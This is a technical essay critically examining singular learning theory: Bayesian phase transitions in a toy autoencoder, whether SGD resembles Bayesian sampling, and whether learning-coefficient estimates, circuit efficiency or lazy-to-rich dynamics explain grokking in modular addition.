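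The squares are harder to analyze. Two arrows at a right angle are on the boundary between interfering and not interfering, and the curvature of the loss depends on which side you approach from. The loss isn't analytic there, although Watanabe's theory assumes that it is. For four features, Chen and colleagues get four different values of λ for the square, from 4 to 5.5. For six features, they have only estimates, such as 5.3 for the plain square and 5.8 for 4+. This is a weakness because seven of the eight transitions they saw in training start from some kind of square.

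### Where the posterior should switch

From pentagon to hexagon, the loss falls by 0.02055 and λ rises by 1.5. If we use only the two leading terms of the free energy, the two regions have equal free energy when n / log n = 1.5/0.02055 ≈ 73, which gives n ≈ 445.

Chen and colleagues add a constant for the prior. Theirs is a standard normal distribution, which makes a parameter vector less likely the longer it is, and the hexagon has longer arrows and larger biases than the pentagon. Half the squared length is 6.378 for the hexagon and 3.624 for the pentagon. The equation becomes

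−0.02055n + 1.5 log n + 2.754 = 0

and its solution is n ≈ 601. The constant matters a good deal here, since each extra unit moves the switch by about 55 samples. It also leaves things out, such as the curvature of the loss around each polygon and the amount of room the pentagon's free parameters have. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these terms are not well understood.

There is also a problem with the scale of the loss. The probability model they define is proportional to exp(−½ × squared error), so the quantity that belongs in the free energy formula is half the squared error. The losses in their table are the full squared error, and they use these in the calculation. Halving them roughly doubles the predicted sample size:

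| Terms included | Losses as tabulated | Losses halved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two leading terms | 445 | 1,010 |
| With the prior constant | 601 | 1,317 |

### Sampling the posterior

To find where the switch actually happens, Chen and colleagues drew parameters from the posterior at a range of sample sizes, with ten random datasets at each. They used the No-U-Turn Sampler, a standard and fairly accurate method for small models. For each dataset, they ran six chains from random starting points and kept 3,000 samples in total. They classified each sample by the number of corners in its outline and the number of positive biases, and checked the classification by inspecting clusters of similar samples.

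The posterior moved from mostly pentagons to mostly hexagons between 600 and 700 samples. With five features instead of six, it moved from squares to pentagons, again as the formula predicts. With four features, the square fits perfectly, and it dominated at every sample size. Below about 400 samples, many draws weren't close to any known polygon, and Chen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from that range.

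So Bayesian phase transitions occur in this model at moderate sample sizes, and they occur between the regions identified by the theory. It is less clear how well the formula predicts their location. If the sampler used the full squared error, 601 is an excellent prediction. If it used the probability model as written, the prediction should have been 1,317, and the neglected constants would have to lower the difference by nearly 6 to bring the prediction down to 650.

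The results at 1,000 samples hint at the second possibility. With the tabulated losses, the formula gives odds of about 50,000 to 1 for the hexagon against 5+, and halving the losses reduces them to about 60 to 1. Chen and colleagues found a small number of 5+ samples in a run of 3,000, which fits the halved losses better, though the neglected constants might explain that too. The match at 600 could then result from two omissions that roughly cancel, but the switch exists whichever explanation is right.

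### Training the same network with SGD

The SGD experiments used 1,000 training examples in batches of 20. In the first set, Chen and colleagues started each network at a 4-gon with a little random noise and trained it for 4,500 epochs. They chose this start so that training would go through high-loss critical points early and the transitions would be easy to see. Even so, only about a quarter of the 30 random seeds produced a transition. In the second set, they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100, where the posterior still covers many kinds of solution.

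In both sets, the loss plateaued at the values of the catalogued polygons. Whenever a run dropped from one plateau to another, the estimated LLC rose. Chen and colleagues call this pattern "opposing staircases". The longest sequence they report goes from a square with two guesses and one silent corner to 4+, then to the pentagon, and finally to 5+.

Some of the estimates along the way were negative, because the random walk had moved to a polygon with lower loss. Chen and colleagues couldn't tune the step size to each polygon, since nobody knows in advance which ones a run will visit. But this experiment requires only the ordering of the plateaus, which these problems didn't change.

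They never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon, a switch they had found by sampling the posterior. They suggest that the move may just be very unlikely at each step. The formula for the network's output points to a stronger reason. At a pentagon whose sixth arrow is zero and whose sixth bias is negative, the sixth feature produces no output on any input, and a small change to its weights or bias has no effect. The gradient for those weights and that bias is therefore exactly zero on every example, so the noise from random batches doesn't move them either. The runs that went on to 5+ presumably reached the pentagon with a sixth feature that still produced some output. 5+ is a true minimum apart from rotation, so the loss has to rise before a network there can reach the hexagon.

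Three free parameters lower the pentagon's λ and so give it extra weight in the posterior. SGD cannot use these three parameters to leave the pentagon.

### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

The missing move from pentagon to hexagon is consistent with Chen and colleagues' hypothesis. They claim only that the "dynamical transitions α → β encountered in neural network training have Bayesian antecedents." They accept that a Bayesian transition may have no counterpart in training, for example when a high barrier separates the two regions.

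An antecedent is a sample size at which the same two regions swap places in the posterior's ranking, even if neither is the most probable region overall. Murfet has written that, because SGD transitions lower the loss, the only real obstacle to an antecedent for large n is the requirement that λ be higher in the new region.

Estimated λ rose in all eight transitions in training. Chen and colleagues then compared the free energies, including the prior constants, and concluded that six of the eight probably have antecedents. The other two, both moves between squares with several silent corners, are inconclusive because the free-energy curves cross at such small sample sizes that slight changes in λ or the constants determine whether they cross at all.

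This test is weaker than it looks. The 18 known critical points form 153 pairs, and in 151 of them the point with the lower loss has the higher estimated λ. So nearly any move between these points that lowered the loss would also have raised the estimate, as the hypothesis predicts, whatever caused the move. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why a network moves from 4+ to the pentagon rather than the hexagon.

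Chen and colleagues derive a condition that is harder to meet. If the transitions in a training run come in the same order as the Bayesian ones, each should have a larger critical sample size than the one before. For the longest sequence, the two leading terms give about 177, 182 and 1,600 samples, using exact values of λ where they exist. The order is right, but the gap between the first two is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. The second figure, for the move from 4+ to the pentagon, is well below the 327 that Chen and colleagues give. They used a rise in λ of 2, which is close to the difference between the two estimated values of λ, but the exact value for the pentagon reduces the rise to 1.24.

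The last step of the sequence, from the pentagon to 5+, shows that an antecedent may have little to do with what the posterior favours. By 1,600 samples, the hexagon has long since overtaken both. At 1,000 samples, the size of the training set, the hexagon was first in the sampled posterior, the pentagon second and 5+ third, yet SGD moved from the pentagon to 5+.

### Does SGD behave like Bayesian inference?

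In these runs n stayed at 1,000, so the posterior didn't change while the network trained. Murfet offers Filan a looser analogy, in which a network that trains for longer has seen more examples in total, but he says clearly that no theorem supports this step. The analogy suits a language model that keeps reading new text, but the autoencoder had seen all its examples after the first of several thousand passes.

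Even if we set n aside, SGD would have to resemble a sampler of the posterior. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) shows that Langevin training, a close relative of SGD, does sample a Bayesian posterior if it runs for long enough. Langevin training computes the gradient on the whole dataset, shrinks the weights slightly at each step and adds Gaussian noise. The temperature T controls this added noise and sets the noise variance that the Bayesian model assumes in the data (T/2), while the strength of the shrinkage sets the prior. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) points out that the noise in ordinary SGD comes instead from the choice of batch and has its own structure.

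*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) summarises the classic result of Mandt and colleagues (2017) that SGD approximates Bayesian inference if its noise is Gaussian with the same constant strength in every direction and the loss is non-degenerate. Neural networks violate both conditions, and the second excludes the models that singular learning theory was developed to study. The 2026 paper also notes that SGD can get stuck along a degenerate direction where a Bayesian learner would not.

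For example, at the pentagon, Langevin noise would randomly move the sixth feature's weights until the feature produced an output again. Batch noise is exactly zero in the directions of those weights, so the feature can remain without output indefinitely.

A defender can answer that SGD resembles Bayesian learning in more than its noise. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, accepts that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning, but cites a derivation by Khan and Rue in which SGD and many other optimisers are approximations of one Bayesian update rule. The derivation relates the rules for single steps, but doesn't establish that SGD visits regions in the order the posterior would favour them. Most of the results about sampling also concern the distribution that training eventually approaches, and the transitions happen before training gets there.

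There is also direct evidence that the choice of optimiser matters. *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD* (2024) compares SGD with natural gradient descent, which multiplies each step by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. In one experiment on images of clothing, the researchers trained a network with SGD, then copied it and continued training the copy with natural gradient descent. The copy's estimated LLC rose steadily after the split, although its step size changed little. The posterior depends on the model, the data and the prior, which were the same for both networks, so it can't by itself explain where each network ended up.

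*Almost Bayesian* (2025) keeps the posterior but limits it to places that SGD can reach. It describes the late stage of training as slow diffusion through a landscape full of obstructions, using an equation that physicists apply to particles in porous materials. In the steady state, SGD behaves like a Bayesian sampler modified to account for which regions are accessible. This fits the autoencoder well, since the hexagon has most of the posterior weight at 1,000 samples and a network at the pentagon can't reach it. But much of the explanation now depends on accessibility, and a description of late training doesn't cover the early transitions.

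Another repair is to keep the dataset fixed instead of letting it grow. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies noisy descent on the loss of one fixed sample, along the set of parameters where that loss is zero, and examines whether the set's singularities could explain how SGD moves. It leaves this question open for near-minimisers, where practical training usually ends up. The toy autoencoder never reaches zero loss, so the result wouldn't apply to it directly.

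Degeneracy could also affect SGD for reasons unrelated to a posterior. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) points out that a degenerate saddle can delay SGD even when there is no barrier. At an ordinary saddle, a small displacement s in the downhill direction grows exponentially. If the loss instead falls only as s⁴, the gradient is proportional to s³ and the escape time to 1/s², so a network that starts half as far from the saddle takes four times as long to leave. This delay depends on steps and starting points, as in the deep linear networks, and it might explain some plateaus that have also been given a Bayesian explanation. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) trained 60 of these toy autoencoders to test whether differences in free energy predict the waiting times.

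Murfet makes a weaker claim than the strong one. He tells Filan that SGD does seem to do what the posterior would in this toy model, but that it is very unclear whether this holds in general. He says the link is easier to defend when the competing solutions are similar than when they are far apart. He also speculates that the effect of the initial weights might enter the free energy through its constant term. That could change which region the formula favours, but the formula still wouldn't give a number of training steps.

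He adds that the LLC is useful even without the link to SGD, because it measures how the loss responds when you perturb the weights. On that reading, the rising estimates describe the autoencoder's loss landscape, where each new plateau leaves the parameters less room to vary. The arrows show why, since a feature the network has started to represent needs its own weights and bias to take particular values.

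## Grokking in modular addition: does complexity fall when generalisation arrives?

In the linear networks and the toy autoencoder, the estimated LLC rose when the loss dropped. Grokking should look different because the training loss is close to zero long before the network starts to generalise. Complexity would have to fall while the training loss hardly changes.

### The task and the two solutions

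Many experiments on grokking use clock arithmetic. Each question consists of two numbers, a and b, between 0 and p − 1, where p is a prime number. The answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. With p = 53, 40 + 20 gives 7. Only 53² = 2,809 questions exist for this p, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on all the others.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described the phenomenon on small, artificially generated datasets of this kind. Their networks' accuracy on unseen examples rose from chance to perfect, in some cases well after the networks had overfitted the training examples. Networks trained on smaller datasets needed more optimisation before they generalised.

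A network can get every training question right in at least two ways. It can memorise the answers, which doesn't help with other questions, or it can use the structure of addition. According to the basin account, the memorised solution constrains more parameters and so has a higher λ, and grokking is the network's late move to the structured solution.

### The estimate peaks and then falls

Cullen and colleagues tested this account at p = 53. Their network has 106 inputs, one for each possible value of a and of b. Each of its 1,024 hidden neurons adds its weight for a to its weight for b and squares the sum. The 53 outputs, one per possible answer, are weighted sums of these squares. Squaring makes the network simple enough to analyse by hand. They trained it for 100,000 passes over 40 per cent of the questions (about 1,123) and saved a checkpoint every 100 passes.

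In the main example, the estimated LLC climbed to a peak and then fell as the network began to generalise. Its curve looked much like that of the validation loss (the loss on unseen questions). The baseline set-up uses a single random seed, but the same pattern appeared with other values of p, widths, learning rates and strengths of weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights a little at each step). This is good evidence for the weak claim, because the estimator uses only the training questions, on which the network's loss barely changes.

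They also track the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions. They take a fall in the trace as a sign that training is moving towards broader, less curved regions, which they also want the LLC to capture. In theory the trace can change when the LLC doesn't, because doubling the curvature in one direction doubles its contribution to the trace but leaves the LLC the same.

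In practice the estimated LLC is less distinct from the trace than λ is, because the sampler's settings make the estimate depend on curvature too. The sampler multiplies the loss by 30, where Lau and colleagues' recipe would use n/log n, about 160 here, and it pulls the walk back with strength γ = 5. Take a direction in which the loss is hw²/2, so that h is its curvature. If the walk runs long enough to settle, w² averages 1/(30h + 5), and the direction adds

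3h / (6h + 1)

to the estimate. The right contribution is 1/2 for any positive h. The formula gives 0.49 for h = 10 but only 0.03 for h = 0.01. When h is small, the result is roughly 3h, so all the gently curved directions together add about three times their share of the Hessian trace. The estimate and the trace would then move together whether or not λ changed. They could part if a few directions became very steep, because each of these can add at most 1/2 to the estimate but any amount to the trace.

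The estimate could therefore fall just because the weights shrank. The loss's curvature along a neuron's outgoing weights is proportional to the fourth power of the size of its incoming weights. For example, halving the incoming weights might reduce this curvature from 0.5 to 0.03 and its contribution to the estimate from 0.375 to 0.08, although the direction would contribute fully to λ in both cases.

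Cullen and colleagues found that varying only γ and the step size on one trained model changed the estimates by orders of magnitude. They conclude that estimates can't be compared exactly with theoretical values, and that the settings must stay fixed when comparing two estimates. They kept the settings fixed, but this doesn't remove the dependence on curvature. Each walk also had only 700 steps, compared with at least 10,000 in Furman and Lau's accuracy tests.

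Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) had already looked for the same effect in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, a weekend hackathon project that estimated the LLC of single-layer networks on this task. Cullen and colleagues cite their results as similar, but a commenter on the post was less convinced. In the networks under discussion, the test loss rose for five checkpoints and then dropped sharply, but the commenter couldn't find the start of generalisation in the LLC curve. If anything, the curve began to rise more steeply there, which the falling training loss could explain. These networks generalised early in training, so this isn't quite a counterexample. A network that is still reducing its training loss may be gaining complexity for that reason while it also finds a simpler rule, and the two effects can't be separated from a single curve.

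*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss et al., 2024) avoids the sampler by using a measure of complexity based on compression. The size of a compressed network is related to λ, but it is the total number of bits needed at one level of error, whereas λ is the number of extra bits needed each time the error is halved. A network that needs 1,000 bits and 10 more per halving has a larger compressed size but a lower λ than one that needs 500 bits and 20 more per halving. So if compressed size fell during grokking, that would be good evidence that the network becomes simpler, but λ might not have fallen.

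### Two formulas for two different models

The estimates of λ are doubtful in absolute terms, so its theoretical value matters. Cullen and colleagues derive formulas for λ in both solutions. With p = 53 and a width of 1,024, these formulas appear to show λ rising when the network generalises.

For the memorising solution, they freeze the incoming weights of the hidden neurons at their random starting values, as in the lazy regime, so only the outgoing weights can vary. Each neuron has p = 53 outgoing weights, and each counts for 1/2, so λ is at most pK/2 for K neurons, or 27,136.

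For the generalising solution, all the weights can vary. Each neuron has 106 incoming and 53 outgoing weights. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four leaves the network's output unchanged, so only 158 directions per neuron affect the output. For K neurons, λ is half the total number of these directions, K(3p − 1)/2, which is 80,896 when p = 53 and K = 1,024.

These formulas describe different models, one with 54,272 adjustable weights and one with 162,816. The memorising solution's λ of 27,136 is lower mainly because it excludes the incoming weights. If those weights were adjustable, as they are in the real network, its λ would be higher.

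The formula for the generalising value also leaves out an upper limit on λ. Both formulas take λ to be half the number of independent ways the network's outputs can change. The training questions have only 1,123 × 53 = 59,519 outputs, so λ can be at most about 29,760 by this method. Even with all 2,809 questions, the limit is about 74,438.

Cullen and colleagues have an answer to the reversed order. They present the full-width value as a generic reference and note that a special solution may use only some of the neurons. In that case, K_eff, the number of distinct neurons in use, replaces K in the formula. λ is then below 27,136 if K_eff is 343 or less, about a third of the width.

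Their experiments don't settle whether a trained network meets this condition. For a fixed p, the final estimated LLC grew in proportion to the width, although networks of every width eventually generalised. They infer that a wide network isn't a small solution plus some redundant neurons. But the estimate would grow in proportion to the width whether networks always used a quarter of their neurons or all of them.

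Replacing K by K_eff also assumes that idle neurons add nothing to λ, which is wrong for the same reason as in deep linear networks. By Cullen and colleagues' definition, a neuron is idle if its outgoing weights are all zero. If its incoming weights aren't zero, changing any outgoing weight changes an output, so the neuron can still add 53/2 = 26.5. Counting the idle neurons this way gives

λ = 79 K_eff + 26.5 (1,024 − K_eff) = 27,136 + 52.5 K_eff

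before any ceiling applies. This is higher than the memorising value however few neurons the solution uses.

| Solution at p = 53 and width 1,024 | λ from the formulas |
| --- | --- |
| Memorising, incoming weights frozen | at most 27,136 |
| Generalising, all neurons in use | 80,896 |
| Generalising, 300 in use, idle neurons ignored | 23,700 |
| Generalising, 300 in use, idle neurons counted | 42,886 |
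| Ceiling for the training questions | 29,760 |
| Ceiling for all the questions | 74,438 |

Weight decay complicates this, because it also shrinks the incoming weights of a neuron that has stopped contributing. A single neuron whose weights are all zero still adds about 26 to λ when taken alone, but for hundreds of them together the sum is only an upper bound. λ could therefore be lower than the 42,886 in the table, perhaps low enough to restore the claimed order, though nobody has shown that it is. A reader of Panickssery and Vaintrob's post similarly asked how many of the free directions came from dead or nearly dead neurons.

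Cullen and colleagues also tested the formula for the generalising solution and found that the final estimate grows linearly with both p and the width, as the formula predicts. But the formula for the memorising solution, pK/2, is also linear in both, so this result doesn't distinguish between them. The slopes do differ, at 26.5 per neuron for memorising and 79 for generalising, but testing them would require absolute values, which the estimator can't provide.

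The derivation for the memorising solution also wrongly assumes that the network fits the whole dataset exactly, including the questions left out of training. A network that does this has generalised. With random frozen incoming weights, fitting every question would also take about 2,800 neurons. With 1,024 neurons, the network can't fit even the 1,123 training questions exactly, because each output has more answers to match than weights.

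So the order of the two values of λ remains a conjecture. It's plausible, since a solution that uses few distinct neurons should leave more freedom than one that uses them all, but so far the evidence comes from the estimated curve rather than an algebraic derivation.

### Is weight decay doing the work?

A fall in complexity could also be a side effect of something else that makes the network generalise. Weight decay is the obvious candidate. If the network's error on every training question were exactly zero, the gradient of the loss would be zero on each question, and so would the noise from random batches. Only weight decay could then change the network's weights.

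Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain grokking through the weight norm, the length of the whole vector of parameters. They plot loss against this norm and find that training loss is L-shaped, staying low however large the weights become, while test loss is U-shaped. A network with large weights can therefore reach zero training loss while its test loss is still high. It generalises later, once weight decay has slowly brought the norm down to the bottom of the U. Using this account, they produced grokking on image, language and molecule tasks, and removed it from algorithmic tasks. The norm isn't their whole explanation, because they attribute the especially dramatic form of grokking on algorithmic data to representation learning.

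A Bayesian can treat weight decay as a prior that favours small weights, but this prior affects the constant term in Watanabe's formula, not the λ log n term. If weight decay selects the generalising solution, the formula may still rank the solutions correctly, but mostly for reasons unrelated to λ.

Models much simpler than neural networks can also grok, which is evidence that grokking doesn't need a change in λ. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a standard method for fitting smooth functions. They also induced it on algorithmic data by adding input dimensions containing spurious information. They suggest that grokking may be possible wherever complexity and error together guide the search for a solution. In linear regression with squared error, that complexity can't be λ, because the loss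 has the same curvature everywhere. λ is therefore the same at every minimum, and training can't move the model to a region where it is lower.

Still, weight decay may have been too weak to matter in Cullen and colleagues' experiments. Their baseline weight decay is 10⁻⁵, and their main example uses a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. Under plain SGD, a weight unaffected by the training questions would shrink by one part in a billion per step, or less than 0.1 per cent over the run's roughly 900,000 steps. An optimiser such as Adam, which scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, can turn the same penalty into much larger steps, but Cullen and colleagues write about SGD throughout. If they used it, weight decay could hardly have caused the fall in complexity on its own, and the small remaining training error is a better candidate. That error can keep changing the hidden weights long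 after the network answers the training questions correctly. This would be a late departure from the lazy regime, which several other accounts of grokking also propose.

The learning-rate experiments are also inconclusive. Cullen and colleagues measure grokking severity as the gap between training accuracy and validation accuracy (accuracy on unseen questions), averaged over the run. They count it only if the network ends with at least 95 per cent validation accuracy. A network that memorises the training questions at once and jumps from near zero to perfect validation accuracy 40 per cent of the way through would score about 0.4. Severity fell steeply as the learning rate rose. Higher learning rates also went with lower peaks in the estimated LLC. Cullen and colleagues interpret this as training taking a route that avoids the sharpest regions, but they stress that they haven't derived this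 from the theory.

Faster training alone can explain part of the drop in severity. A network that follows the same path ten times faster will generalise after 4 per cent of the run instead of 40, and its severity will fall to about 0.04. But speed alone wouldn't change the height of the peaks, so the lower peaks suggest that large steps lead the network through a different part of the landscape. Because the estimate depends on curvature, that part could have lower curvature without being more degenerate.

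### From lower λ to better generalisation

A fall in λ, if it occurs, might explain why the network starts to get unseen questions right. The usual argument for this relies on Watanabe's theorem, which Murfet explained to Filan, that the expected Bayesian generalisation error exceeds its minimum by about λ/n.

The theorem requires λ to be defined at a minimum of the population loss. For this task the natural population is the full set of 2,809 questions. A network that has memorised 1,123 of them and fails on the rest generally isn't at a minimum of that loss, because small changes to its weights would improve its other answers, so strictly it has no λ. If the 1,123 training questions are treated as the whole population, the memorising and generalising solutions can both have a λ. But the theorem then covers only new draws from those 1,123 questions, which the memorising network answers correctly.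 The theorem therefore can't compare the two solutions on unseen questions under either choice of population.

The values are also far too large for the theorem to be useful. With λ = 27,136 and n = 1,123, the predicted excess error is about 24, whereas a network that always gave the average answer would have an excess error of about 0.5. Even the lowest value in Cullen and colleagues' range for the memorising solution, about 2,783, gives 2.5. The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues more generally that Watanabe's approximation is exact in the limit of infinite data, but that with finite data its errors can be very large for a network with many parameters, perhaps exponentially large in the number of parameters.

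Joar Skalse goes further in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, arguing that the theory does not explain generalisation in neural networks. A Bayesian learner may well prefer functions with low λ, but which functions those are depends on how the architecture turns parameters into functions, and whether they are the right ones depends on the world. As an example, Skalse describes a learning machine with 15 parameters that fits polynomials of degree 4. The theory fully applies to this machine. A commenter replied that many parameter settings give the zero function and many give other polynomials, and wasn't sure which would be simpler under the theory.

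The answer is neither for at least one machine of this size. In this machine, the constant term is a single parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two parameters, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴, which makes 15 in all. Each coefficient contributes 1/2 to λ whether it is zero or not, because (ab)² and (ab − 1)² both have λ = 1/2. So λ is 5/2 at the most degenerate parameters for both the zero polynomial and any polynomial with no zero coefficients. The machine is biased towards the zero polynomial, but only through the multiplicity, which belongs to the much smaller log log n term. Rearranging the products so that the constant term has five parameters and the coefficient of x⁴ has one would change this bias, but the theorems would still apply.

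Suppose the correct answers to the 1,686 unseen modular addition questions followed some other rule. The training set, the training run and the curve of the estimated LLC, including its peak, would all be the same, but validation accuracy would stay low. The fall in the LLC therefore can't be enough by itself to produce generalisation.

In *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, Foré partly agrees with the criticism. He accepts that there is a gap between what people want from a theory of deep learning, such as results about generalisation from finite samples, and what singular learning theory currently provides. He would have described this gap at the start of the post, perhaps in a table. But he regards Skalse's preferred approach as a study of singular models too, and sees no reason why researchers couldn't relate it to λ.

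A defender can also answer the example of the changed rule. The researchers chose the training questions at random, so a rule that fails only on the other questions would be a remarkable coincidence. A function that is wrong on at least 10 per cent of all the questions has a chance of less than 1 in 10⁵¹ of being right on 1,123 random ones. A code fixed beforehand can specify about 10⁴⁵ functions with 150 bits, so the chance that any function among them with that error rate fits the training set is below one in a million. A network that fits the training questions with so short a description therefore almost certainly gets most of the others right.

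This links simplicity to generalisation, and it requires only that a short description turns out to fit, not that we assume in advance that the world is simple. But the link depends on the total number of bits, as in a compression measure, whereas λ is only the number of extra bits needed for each halving of the error. At λ = 23,700, the lowest value in the table for a generalising network, a single halving would take far more than 150 bits.

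## Grokking in modular addition: gradual circuits and delayed feature learning

The estimated LLC reduces a network's loss landscape to one number, so it doesn't show what the network is computing while its test accuracy is still low. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out these computations in detail for a small transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. They found that the mechanism behind its correct answers had been developing for thousands of steps before the test loss fell.

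### A circuit that grows during the plateau

Nanda and colleagues trained the single-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible questions, using strong weight decay and computing each weight update from the whole training set. The model soon got every training question right, but its test accuracy reached nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 epochs.

The trained network does addition by turning numbers into angles. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and a full turn brings you back to the start, which takes care of the remainder. The network gives each candidate answer c a score, called a logit, that is close to a weighted sum of the waves

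cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At the right answer every cosine equals 1. A single frequency would barely separate right from wrong. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998 against 1 for the right one. If all five waves had equal weight, that answer would get about 1.4 against 5.

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network relies on this mechanism, or circuit, by removing parts of its output. Removing any one of the key frequencies made the loss much worse. Keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the other components of the logits were slightly harmful.

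They turned these deletions into two progress measures, quantities that track how far a mechanism has developed at each checkpoint. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies remain in its output, and it falls once the circuit can produce correct answers by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training questions when the key frequencies are removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorized answers and rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

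| Period | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The sum of the squared weights also falls during circuit formation, so three quantities are already changing while training and test loss are flat. Not all of the changes are gradual, though. The weights become sparser in frequency quite sharply, mostly during cleanup, and the restricted loss curve bends when grokking begins.

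Why does the test loss wait for cleanup? The memorised part of the network gives confident wrong answers to new questions, and the circuit has to outweigh them. A toy model in Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, allows a rough calculation. On a test question, let the circuit add g to the logit of the right answer while memorisation adds m to one wrong answer, and let the other 111 answers get zero. The network then gives the right answer a probability of

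e^g / (e^g + e^m + 111)

Suppose g rises steadily from 3 to 7 while m falls from 7 to 3. The probability rises from 2 per cent to 10, 36, 71 and then 89 per cent. Accuracy depends only on which logit is highest, so the answer changes from wrong to right when g passes m. In a real network, the margin differs between questions, so accuracy rises over a range of steps, but it can still rise much faster than g does.

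The two solutions can still differ in complexity, because a smooth path can join a region of high λ to one of low λ. Gradual change may also explain the shape of the LLC curve in Cullen and colleagues' network, since complexity could peak while a network holds both a memorised solution and a growing circuit, then fall during cleanup.

Grokking in modular addition is harder to reconcile with the idea that complexity determines when the change happens. The network keeps moving throughout the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, rather than resting near a memorising solution until something dislodges it. The visible jump comes when one gradually changing quantity overtakes another. This training run also has no batch noise, which removes one reason to expect training to behave like a Bayesian sampler. Cullen and colleagues justify their Bayesian reading of grokking partly by the resemblance between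 noisy SGD and Langevin sampling.

Someone could test this by estimating the LLC at Nanda and colleagues' checkpoints. If falling complexity drives the change, the estimate should start falling before the restricted loss does. If the estimate starts falling only around epoch 9,400, that would suggest the drop in complexity is a by-product of cleanup.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss, for example, uses the five frequencies of the final network, so it would miss progress on any frequency that the network later dropped. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't predict when the transition will happen.

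### Circuit efficiency

Nanda and colleagues suspected that weight decay drives both the growth of the circuit and the cleanup. Varma and colleagues turned this into a theory that makes predictions. A network that already gets every training question right can still lower its cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for classification) by raising the logits of the right answers. Larger logits usually need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it gets large logits from small weights, and training with weight decay favours such circuits.

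On this account, grokking needs a generalising circuit that is more efficient than memorisation but slower to learn. The network memorises first, and weight decay then shifts its weights towards the more efficient circuit. Varma and colleagues simulated this with two lookup tables in place of circuits and got the usual grokking curve. The test loss never fell when they made the generalising table less efficient, and the delay disappeared when they let both tables grow at the same speed.

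Efficiency should also depend on the amount of data. Each additional question gives a memorising circuit one more answer to store, while a generalising circuit already produces the right answer. So there should be a critical dataset size below which memorising is more efficient. Varma and colleagues tested the premise by comparing generalising networks with networks forced to memorise random answers. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, but the size of the generalising networks' weights didn't change.

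They then predicted that grokking could be reversed. They trained networks on all the questions until the networks generalised, then continued training them on a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell to near zero, even though the networks had already learned the rule and the subset contained no new questions. They call this ungrokking. Near the critical size, a network might also end up with a mixture of both circuits. In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 questions, at least six settled at a middling test accuracy. One run stayed at about 55 per cent for ten million epochs before rising to 100 per cent.

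These predictions were unusual, and their success is the best evidence for any of the accounts in this section. However, Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification. Networks that had already generalised kept a test accuracy of about 70 per cent with 800 to 1,000 questions, whereas a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach the same accuracy. If dataset size alone determined which circuit dominates, it wouldn't matter whether the network had already generalised.

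A critical dataset size doesn't by itself distinguish efficiency from λ, because λ might also rise with the number of memorised answers. The role of weight decay is more informative. Varma and colleagues predicted that changing the strength of weight decay wouldn't move the point at which networks ungrok, since it penalises both circuits by the same rule. In their experiments on modular addition, the curves for different strengths overlapped almost perfectly. If training traded small weights against low λ, stronger weight decay should shift the balance and move the transition, unless the circuits' rankings by weight size and by λ happen to reverse at the same dataset size.

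The loss function adds the weight penalty to the average loss per question. In Watanabe's formula, the penalty would therefore be part of L and be multiplied by n, whereas a fixed prior affects only the constant. On this reading, the generalising solution has a lower L. If it also has a lower λ, as the basin account assumes, both leading terms are lower for that solution, so no trade-off between them could determine when the switch happens.

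The simulation separates efficiency from degeneracy more cleanly. The efficiency of each lookup table enters only through the weight penalty, so changing it leaves the rest of the loss landscape, including its degeneracy, unchanged. Grokking still disappears. That isn't surprising in a model built to illustrate the efficiency theory, but the same manipulation would be a fair test in a transformer. One could increase weight decay only on the weights that carry a grokked network's key frequencies. The efficiency theory predicts that the network will abandon the circuit, perhaps for one with other frequencies. An account based on the degeneracy of the unpenalised loss gives no reason to expect this change.

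The theory's biggest limitation is that it relies on weight decay, yet grokking also happens without it. Varma and colleagues therefore call their explanation incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent has some other tendency that favours the same circuit, and that weight decay adds to it.

### From fixed features to learned ones

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) explain the delay without relying on weight decay. They propose that a grokking network starts in the lazy regime, where it fits the training data by reweighting its initial features. If those features suit the task badly, the fit doesn't generalise. Later the network changes its features, and the test loss falls.

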